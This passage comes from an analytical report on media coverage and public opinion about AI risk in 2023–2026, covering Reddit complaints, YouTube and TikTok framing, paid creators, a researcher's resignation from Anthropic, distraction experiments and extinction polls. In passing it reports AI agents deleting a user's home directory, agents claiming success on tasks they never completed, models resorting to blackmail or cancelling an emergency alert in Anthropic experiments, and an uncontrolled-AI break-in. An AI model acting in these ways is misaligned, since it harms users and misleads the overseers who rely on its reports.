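| Surveillance alone | 21,638 | 3.8% |
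| Cybersecurity | 14,181 | 2.5% |
| AI agents that act without permission | 8,933 | 1.6% |
| Political disinformation alone | 2,087 | 0.4% |

Existential risk has no category of its own. The nearest one, anxiety and existential distress, combines fear of extinction with dread about losing one's career. Rowe and colleagues also kept posts about hypothetical harms only if the writer clearly expressed distress, so their rules would exclude a calm argument that AI could kill everyone but include a panicked post making the same argument. The number of posts about extinction could therefore be higher or lower than the category's 40,959. The category's 7.1% share is coincidentally close to the 7% of harm-reporting news articles that mentioned existential risk, but the two figures measure different things.

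Some posts do describe people literally losing control of an AI system, on a small scale. Posts about agents that act without permission rose steeply in early 2026, as companies released AI tools that can operate a person's computer. One user found that an agent had deleted their entire home directory while they were away. Others described agents that reported success on tasks they had never completed. The posts end in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in.

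Users also write about surveillance and misinformation differently from experts. Their posts about surveillance are less often about governments than about devices and employers, such as a smart speaker that comments on the emotion in its owner's voice or a company whose software records its employees' calls. Among posts about misleading content, the largest group is about deepfakes, particularly fake sexual images. Posts about political disinformation, which the news covers often, are rare. Four times as many posts mourned a chatbot companion that a company had changed or withdrawn.

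More than 70% of the posts describe a harm to the person writing. People notice a wrong tax calculation sooner than a concentration of power, and Rowe and colleagues found too few posts about power or environmental damage to give either its own category. Their study is good evidence of what bothers users in daily life but weak evidence of what they fear for society. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

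The totals are approximate. The researchers checked 100 posts, half of which Gemini had flagged. Their scores imply that 15 of the 50 flagged posts were not about a harm from AI, and that Gemini had wrongly rejected one of the other 50. Gemini rejected about 5.2 million posts in all, so at that rate it missed roughly 100,000. The published recall of 97% applies to the balanced sample. Across the whole collection, it would be nearer 80%, but this estimate is very rough because it depends on a single post. Rowe and colleagues did the work at Google, which makes some of the products that people were complaining about.

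### YouTube, TikTok and X

Social media posts can sound less alarmed than press coverage. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how five channels presented the use of language models in health between December 2022 and December 2024. It covered 21,773 items, including 2,254 news articles, 634 press releases about research, and posts and videos from Reddit, YouTube and TikTok. A program scored each item's tone from its words, on a scale from 0 (very negative) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (very positive).

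TikTok and YouTube had the most positive tone, while news was roughly neutral on average and more negative than any other channel. Tone became more positive over the two years. Ordinary users on TikTok and Reddit were less likely to mention risks than journalists or research institutions. Inaccurate information was the most frequently mentioned risk across all the channels. Video creators also sounded more certain, with one describing chatbots as "the doctors you can always trust".

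These results are consistent with the many complaints on Reddit, because Rowe and colleagues selected posts about harms while Zhou and colleagues selected posts about health. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has little reason to mention human extinction. Zhou and colleagues also sorted risks into four types, concerning individuals, care, information and accountability, none of which covers extinction.

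A smaller study of YouTube comes closer to measuring existential risk. Omeonga wa Kayembe (2025), in *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI*, used titles and descriptions to sort 157 videos about AI by theme. Ethical and existential risks appeared in 23 videos (15%), compared with six each for privacy and lost jobs. This is nearly the reverse of the order in news articles, where privacy came up more often than extinction. But the category combines existential risk with every other ethical concern, and creators choose titles they think will attract viewers, so a title may not reflect what the video is mostly about.

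Early studies of Twitter, now called X, had a narrower focus. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) used tweets from the two weeks before and after the pause letter of March 2023 to trace support for and opposition to ChatGPT. To find knowledgeable users, it searched for tweets that contained both "ChatGPT" and a technical term such as "LLM", so it missed warnings about AI that lacked either one. *Global Sentiment Toward Health AI at the Dawn of the ChatGPT Era* found that strong negative emotions in posts about health AI clustered around existential narratives.

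None of these studies counts extinction, surveillance, misinformation and cyberattacks separately on X, YouTube or TikTok, so they cannot show whether social media as a whole give extinction more or less space than the news does.

### Ranking and titles

On social media, the number of people who see posts about a danger matters more than the number of posts. Platforms use a ranking program that predicts which posts each user will watch, share or answer, and shows those first. If frightening posts attract more replies, the program will tend to rank them higher, even if nobody at the company wants to promote fear.

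It is plausible that fear extends a post's reach, but outsiders can seldom test this. In the study of health AI on X, fearful posts reached close to 8,000 users on average. To show that fear extended their reach, researchers would have to compare them with calm posts from the same accounts, because an account with many followers reaches more people whatever it posts. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (2026), a study of frightening TikTok videos about food, points to a slower process in which old videos continue to draw comments. The researchers could see when comments arrived, but not when TikTok had shown a video or to whom, so they couldn't tell whether people were returning to old videos or TikTok was showing them to new viewers.

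Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel *Species* has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment. The video flopped at first. Spartz then changed the word "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video went on to reach 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

Spartz based the new word, "murder", on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. He may have meant a second scenario in the company's June 2025 follow-up, in which many models canceled an emergency alert, leaving a fictional executive to die in a server room. If so, the term had some basis, although researchers had contrived the situation. The word also focused attention on a side experiment.

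We have only Spartz's account of what happened, and YouTube might have begun to recommend the video for a reason other than the change of title. But a creator who sees such a jump will naturally draw a lesson from it. Spartz has since moved from industry news to stories about how AI could take over the world, because telling stories evokes "the most primal caveman emotion".

Alarming video titles about AI research can spread without anyone lying. Researchers publish a long paper with several results, many creators make videos about it, and the video with the most alarming accurate detail gets the most views. People who know the paper only from their feeds will then have a more frightening impression of it than people who read all of it.

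### Paid creators

Groups that worry about existential risk have begun to pay for some of this content. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes three such efforts:

- The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks. They had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could mean automation at work as well as catastrophe.
- ControlAI, a British nonprofit, works with established YouTube channels. One of the resulting titles was "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".
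- The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since it launched a programme for digital media in 2025. Its application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year.

ControlAI gets far more views through such partnerships than through its own YouTube channel, whose videos together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. ControlAI was paying to reach an existing audience, and many of those viewers would presumably have watched whatever the channel published that day. The view counts therefore don't show that the public had become interested in ControlAI's message.

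The groups say they are correcting a lack of awareness. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, speaks of a "massive awareness gap" and points out that people now get much of their information from online creators. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. That finding shows a difference in priorities but not a lack of awareness, because people who have heard of the risk and consider it unlikely would also rank it low.

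The campaign is also a change of strategy. For about a decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading universities, governments and other elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, decided that the field now had plenty of research on how AI might evade control and needed people to explain it. He told the fellows to avoid jargon. He tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die", and says they usually want to hear more.

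Sponsored videos about AI aren't always alarming. Some explain how researchers measure AI's progress and don't discuss the worst predictions. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI and jobs, for an audience that is about 70% women. Hank Green, who presents *SciShow*, said after the paid episode that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He has also done unsponsored interviews with critics of AI companies' hype. The money has probably increased the number of videos about AI more than it has changed what established creators believe.

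On the technology industry's side, Meta, OpenAI and investors allied with President Trump back super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. These groups call people who warn of extinction "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the super PACs as wealthy but gives no figure for their spending on online creators, so readers can't tell from its report which side pays for more videos.

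David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. The Reddit study gives some reason to doubt this, because the most common complaints there were about products that people had used themselves. Users could notice that a chatbot had invented a fact or broken their code without a nonprofit warning them about AI. People who post complaints on Reddit are not typical consumers, but their posts show that AI can become unpopular without warnings of extinction.

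### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence.

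In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared the response with those to two earlier resignations, Jan Leike's from OpenAI in May 2024 and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. *Fortune*, which published the article, disclosed that its journalists had used generative AI as a research tool. The last figure in the table comes from paddo's (2026) blog post *I Agree With Jacob*.

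| Person | What he wrote | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | At OpenAI, safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | The companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million in two days, 169 million by 13 September |

Coxon's post reached about 100 times as many views as Sharma's over a similar period. Leike's post complained about a company's priorities, while Coxon's was about everyone's survival, though Lichtenberg calls the two posts "nearly identical". That difference may explain part of the gap between Coxon's and Leike's view counts, but it can't explain the gap with Sharma, whose words were at least as dramatic as Coxon's.

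The same person can count more than once in a post's views. If the figure of 169 million adds up all seven posts, someone who read the whole thread would count seven times. People can also view a post without agreeing with it. Lichtenberg overlooks both points when he writes that "over 100 million accounts on X" are telling us that the public is ready for this message.

Reporters covering Coxon's departure had something close to confirmation from inside Anthropic, which earlier departures had lacked. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent AI. He put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Then Anthropic's chief executive,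 Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", though according to paddo he also published a plan to keep building.

### From X to television

The news picked up the post within hours. The technology website The Next Web published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) shortly after midnight in California. The story already included Hubinger's reply, and its headline stayed close to what Coxon had written.

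Later versions made the danger sound greater or the speaker more important. The next evening, the presenter of PBS News Hour's *September 9, 2026* opened by announcing that "a top A.I. researcher" had quit. Coxon had inside knowledge, but more senior people had given similar warnings before him. On 10 September, less than two days after the thread was posted, the entertainment website Comic Sands called it an "alarming rant" in *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) and illustrated the article with a screenshot from the CNN interview that had followed the thread.

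The deadline also changed as the estimate spread. Lichtenberg reports Hubinger's estimate as a chance of extinction within a decade, which would mean by 2036. In paddo's blog post, "within a decade" became "this decade", which would leave only about four years.

Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent senator on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg writes that no earlier warning had prompted such a fast response from both sides of American politics.

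By the following Monday, 14 September, the story had widened beyond one employee. Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with the words "Doomsday warning!" and reported that leading AI developers were calling for a slowdown. ABC and NBC led their evening newscasts with the subject, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). A day later, ABC's David Muir began with President Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a president with a high IQ.

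Muir also attributed the estimate of more than 10% to "a former AI researcher". In Lichtenberg's account, the figure came from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, who still worked there. Muir seems to have merged Coxon's resignation with Hubinger's number. The mistake simplified the story and arguably made it less striking, since it left out that the estimate came from a senior current employee.

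Much of the detail about these broadcasts comes from conservative critics, who had a reason to select the most dramatic lines. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) complained that the networks were offering "forecasts, not facts". Extinction is a forecast, and viewers can't learn from an exclamation such as "Doomsday warning!" how likely it is or who disagrees. But developers had in fact called for a slowdown, and Guthrie's guest, the journalist Josh Tyrangiel, based his concern partly on the Hugging Face break-in, which had already happened.

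Bonilla, who writes for the conservative website NewsBusters, went further and accused the "Elitist Media" of a campaign to help AI companies capture their regulators. He weakens the charge himself by praising CBS for covering the same story with more nuance and letting viewers decide. Other sceptics questioned Coxon himself. On the conservative website Townhall, Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, said in the headline that the story had become "a lot more complicated". Coxon had little to gain financially from leaving when he did. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that he told Axios he had resigned two months before his stock options would have vested.

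Serazio argued that even a sincere warning could serve as advertising. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides of the debate had polarised the field, so that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it. She said the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention.

In Britain, a warning about AI that reaches national television tends to spread to other broadcasters. A Mission Control study, described in Prolific North's *80,000 mentions and most are negative*, found that national television and radio set the agenda by framing AI as an existential risk or a flashpoint. Commercial talk stations turn those headlines into debates and phone-ins, and regional radio mostly follows. Mission Control isn't a neutral observer, since it complains that broadcasters receive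 too few positive stories about AI. The pattern fits the idea of amplification stations because each kind of programme reshapes the message for its own audience.

No count of airtime or articles for September 2026 seems to be available, so nobody can yet compare the surge in size with the one in May 2023. It lasted at least two weeks. The Fox News column appeared on 19 September, and on 22 September an *Irish Times* article, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), was still discussing the coverage. According to the line below its headline, the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

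### Why this warning and not the others?

One of Lichtenberg's two explanations is that the public had already turned against the AI industry because of its data centres. In polls in February and March 2026, a majority opposed them for the first time. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Coxon was therefore accusing companies that his audience already distrusted, whereas Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, before data centres were a political issue.

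The timing fits Coxon and Sharma, but fits the employees' letter of July 2026 less well. That letter appeared months after public opinion had turned, yet Lichtenberg himself writes that the political response to it didn't match the one in September. A hostile public may have been necessary for Coxon's success, but it evidently wasn't enough. People who object to higher electricity bills also don't necessarily believe that AI could cause extinction. Lichtenberg gives little weight to another possible cause, the Hugging Face break-in, which had made uncontrolled AI much easier to picture.

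His other explanation is an *availability cascade*, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge a claim more plausible when examples of it come easily to mind. If they hear it often, they find it more convincing and repeat it, so others hear it more often too. The process can start by chance, for example when a large account happens to share one post before another, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

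A related idea, the *information cascade*, shows why widespread agreement may reflect little evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person has private evidence that points the right way two times out of three. People announce their opinions in turn, hearing the earlier opinions but not the evidence behind them. If the first two people endorse the claim, the third should too, even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position and should also endorse the claim, whatever their own evidence.

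A million endorsements then contain no more information than the first two. The chance that the claim is false is still

(1/3)² ÷ ((1/3)² + (2/3)²) = 20%

If ten people had judged independently and all agreed, the chance would be only about 0.1%. Lichtenberg begins his article with "the wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly", but crowds are wise only when their members judge independently, which people in a cascade don't do.

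The cascade explanation is hard to test because it would have worked equally well if Sharma's post had reached 100 million views instead. Researchers would need X's records of who saw Coxon's post, in what order, and whether they shared it before or after seeing that others had. Those records would show how the warning spread, but not whether it was true. People who resented data centres would have been just as receptive to a false accusation against AI companies, and it would have spread just as far in a cascade.

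Support from Coxon's colleagues is better evidence for his claims than the number of views. Hubinger, Marks and Benton could compare what he wrote with what they had seen at Anthropic, so their agreement makes it more likely that he described the company fairly. Their agreement is weaker evidence about the chance of extinction, because nobody can observe that from inside a company and because three people who work on the same problem for the same employer have probably influenced one another's opinions.

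## What do alarming stories about AI do to the people who read them?

In the largest experiments so far, headlines about AI catastrophe made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause one, but there was no consistent sign that they cared less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. This is evidence against the common complaint that such stories distract readers from harms AI already causes. There is much less evidence on how the stories affect journalists and politicians, or how years of warnings affect audiences. Polls from September 2026 found widespread fear of extinction, but they can't show how much of it came from the news.

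### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces concern about immediate harms. Three days after the pause letter of March 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". In their view, the letter ignored the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. They overstated their case a little in saying that the letter ignored synthetic media, since they also praised its proposal for watermarks.

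The argument returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and calls by several chief executives for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. A sincere warning could distract people just as well, so her argument doesn't depend on the executives being insincere.

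Industry figures and independent critics have both complained about the attention given to the idea that AI will end the world. Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*, reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, considered debates about extinction a waste of "the public's mind space". Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that constant attention to the end of the world had "made the situation worse".

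These writers don't always say who is being distracted. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute named both "the public and regulators". Journalists are a third possibility, and testing whether people are distracted would require a different method for each group.

| Who loses sight of immediate harms | The claim | What could test it |
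|---|---|---|
| Readers | People who read about extinction worry less about immediate harms | Experiments with different stories |
| Journalists | Extinction stories replace stories about immediate harms | Counts of both kinds of story over time |
| Policymakers | Politicians who prepare for extinction do less about immediate harms | Records of laws, hearings and budgets |

### What happened when people read the headlines

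Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether such narratives distract readers from those harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Gilardi and four colleagues argued generally for such research in a 2024 comment, *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*.

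Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used three main measures:

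- *Capability* was how likely people thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it.
- *Likelihood* was how probable they thought the outcome was within ten years.
- *Impact* was how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The first experiment measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised that the capability question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they measured those two separately in the second experiment and all three in the third.

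They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which stopped them from choosing their predictions after seeing the data. But with so many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The table therefore gives P values adjusted for the number of tests. A low value means chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
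|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
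| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines alarmed people, but only a little. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the range of a five-point scale. There was little sign that the headlines also distracted people from immediate risks, which should have lowered their ratings of those risks. Six of the seven estimates rose, although only one of those rises was clearly more than chance.

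The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate risks, which narrowly missed the 5% threshold for significance. A supporter of the distraction hypothesis could fairly cite it. It did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, whose published figures imply that the true change was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. Chance does not easily explain the gap between the two results. It could be partly because half the people in the second experiment were British, or because each participant in that experiment rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind instead of all of them.

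In the third experiment, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, focused on this result but left out that people rated the impact of both kinds of risk about equally.

### What a few minutes of reading can't show

Hoes and Gilardi say in their title that these narratives "do not distract", but in the article they report no "consistent evidence" that the narratives distract. The article's wording is safer, although the third experiment makes a large immediate effect on American readers unlikely.

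The experiments measured opinions once, right after people had read five headlines. They can't show whether the extra alarm lasted until the next day, or whether hundreds of such stories over several years would add up to a larger effect. In ordinary life, people also choose what to read and talk about it with friends. Someone absorbed in videos about extinction may stop reading about facial recognition, which can't happen when a researcher chooses the headlines.

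Rating scales may also be a poor way to detect distraction, because people can rate every risk highly even though their time is limited. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank risks, which forces a choice, but their article doesn't report results for the rankings or for questions about signing a petition for responsible AI or supporting AI policies. Their data are public, so other researchers could check these results.

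None of the groups saw the same warning from different people, or with and without a comparison to nuclear war. There seems to be little experimental evidence on whether readers respond more strongly to a scientist than to a chief executive, or whether mentioning nuclear weapons makes them more afraid.

### An earlier experiment with Pandora's box

Obozintsev's (2018) master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, found even less effect. In the study, 176 American students each read one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. One version had a "social progress" frame and described benefits to medicine. Another had a "Pandora's box" frame and described insurers who might raise depressed customers' fees. The third version contained both frames, and the fourth contained neither.

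Neither frame by itself changed the students' hopes, fears or opinions about AI. The only significant result was that the two together were associated with more positive feelings. Obozintsev suggested that an article might seem more credible when it acknowledged the dangers. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because the thesis tested 12 outcomes for three effects each, and 36 tests would produce about two significant results even if the article had no influence.

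The sample was also small. With 176 people, the experiment would probably have missed an effect as large as Hoes and Gilardi's 0.28. The "Pandora's box" version was about privacy, so the experiment didn't test the effect of stories about machines escaping control. Many students already had such stories in mind. When Obozintsev asked what AI made them think of, they mentioned robots taking over the world or *The Terminator*, whichever version they had read.

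### Do extinction stories crowd out other news and other laws?

No experiment on readers can settle whether extinction stories take space from other stories. From 2022 to 2024, they probably took little, because they made up only about 7% of the articles that reported a harm. That count contradicts the claim in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) that existential risk "gets most of the attention".

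September 2026 may have been different. To find out, researchers would have to count stories about surveillance or discrimination before, during and after the surge. The surge did prompt some articles about immediate harms, including Lennard's column and Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). Two opinion pieces are too few to show a trend, but crowding out would be expected to reduce such articles, not prompt them. Jacobin also raised a different worry, that exaggerating AI's abilities encourages armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready.

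For policymakers, much depends on which rules they choose. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted mandatory safeguards and "a comprehensive testing regime". Such tests could catch a biased hiring program as well as a dangerous agent, but testing only whether a model could help build weapons would miss the hiring program. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, which would help people worried about either kind of harm. Still, a politician who spends a year on superintelligence may have less time for working conditions. Legislative records could show whether this has happened, but most writers who claim it has don't cite any.

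### The technopanic argument

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues fear that alarming stories lead to too much regulation. They call the reaction to AI a *technopanic*, an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. In their account, news outlets compete to publish the most outlandish claims, and frightened politicians adopt strict rules that "chill or cancel beneficial innovation". They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue calmly.

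Lennard thinks talk of extinction helps companies avoid dealing with the harm they do, while Weiss-Blatt and colleagues think it leads to rules that restrict companies. Both could be right if such talk led to strict rules on advanced models and neglect of everything else. But anyone who cites the same warnings as evidence for both claims has to say which rules they mean.

The evidence for a technopanic consists largely of striking examples. *Time* advertised a June 2023 cover story with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". In an essay for the same magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an AI research institute, wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. These examples show that some published rhetoric was extreme, but not that lawmakers acted on it. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt says that governments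 received proposals for stringent AI laws "shortly after" the doom headlines. But the headlines and the proposals both came shortly after the release of ChatGPT, which could have caused them. A proposal also blocks nothing until it becomes law. To show that a law did more harm than good, a critic would have to identify a useful product it delayed and weigh that loss against any harm the law prevented.

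The Daily Wire (2026) made a similar argument about Coxon, stressing that he wanted governments to regulate AI and slow it down. Many Americans seemed to agree with him. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a *Politico* poll in which 48% wanted to pause development to reduce risks and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarised its own poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

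In a third poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% said companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Fear of extinction could lead people to want regulation, but the poll suggests they may also want it because they worry about misuse or distrust AI companies. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting autonomously. Nearly three quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

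### Fatigue and disbelief

Repeated alarm might also wear people out. The commentator Andrew Doyle wrote in September 2026 that people jaded by exaggerated climate warnings would instinctively dismiss warnings about AI. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026), after the warnings of 2023 people began using AI for work and children's parties and stopped talking about extinction.

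Some polls fit this description. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, the figure was 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported 36% in a survey from late 2024 with nearly the same wording. But interest came back in September 2026, so any fatigue was temporary. People might have stopped talking about extinction in between because little new happened, then started again because of the Hugging Face break-in.

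Readers in 2023 didn't seem tired of frightening stories either. Weiss-Blatt cites a *Guardian* writer who said the newspaper's article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its article on the best-case scenarios.

In the *Politico* poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The Express Tribune gave no earlier figures, so it is unclear whether repeated warnings have made people more suspicious.

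### Fear without action

People can fear that AI will destroy humanity and still find it useful. In an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 Americans, discussed in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) also found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened.

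Syharat and colleagues suspect that stories about risk change how people use AI rather than whether they use it. Someone worried about privacy may tell a chatbot very little and give up after one poor answer. The answer is poor partly because the chatbot had so little information, but the user takes it as proof that AI is unreliable and becomes even more guarded. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis as a whole. It is more plausible for fears about privacy than for fears about extinction, because withholding details from a chatbot can protect a user's privacy but does nothing to prevent extinction.

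Fear of extinction didn't seem to affect people's political priorities much before September. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, so only about one in 14 of those who held the belief named it, hardly more than among voters generally.

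Jain's title overstates the results. A voter who picks the cost of living and healthcare may still care about extinction but think that it is far off or that politicians can do little about it.

### Polls before and after September 2026

The polls on extinction can't form a single trend because they asked different questions.

| Date | Source | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% |
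| November 2023 | YouGov | The same | 43% |
| Late 2024 | MarketingProfs | Nearly the same | 36% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo and YouGov, in SmarterArticles | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument, in Jain | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | *Politico*, in The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
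| 30 September 2026 (published) | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

A person who gives extinction a 5% chance could be concerned about it without calling it likely, so the difference between the 27% from early summer and the 73% from September is not evidence that fear nearly tripled. *Politico*'s 63% includes 26% who chose "moderate", and only 17% thought destruction "almost certain".

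YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. The rise could have come at any time in those three years. Earlier surveys on broader questions found no such divide. In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. An October 2025 Clearer Thinking study of 16 worries about AI found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern.

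General opinion of AI barely changed. In late September 2026, 53% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier, a difference that could be due to chance. The Pew survey came before the Hugging Face break-in and the September coverage, so it is mainly useful as a baseline for later polls.

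Worry about jobs rose sharply before the surge. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities went from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). People worry less about their own jobs. In the late 2024 survey, 72% were not concerned that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI.

Concern about misinformation and surveillance is harder to track. Before September 2026, YouGov asked about the effects of technology in general and found that 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, 76% about government surveillance and 41% that a technology would end the human race. The Seismic Foundation's ranking also put existential risk below more everyday worries. No pollster seems to have repeated either set of questions since the surge, so it is unclear whether the order has changed.

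### Did the coverage change people's minds?

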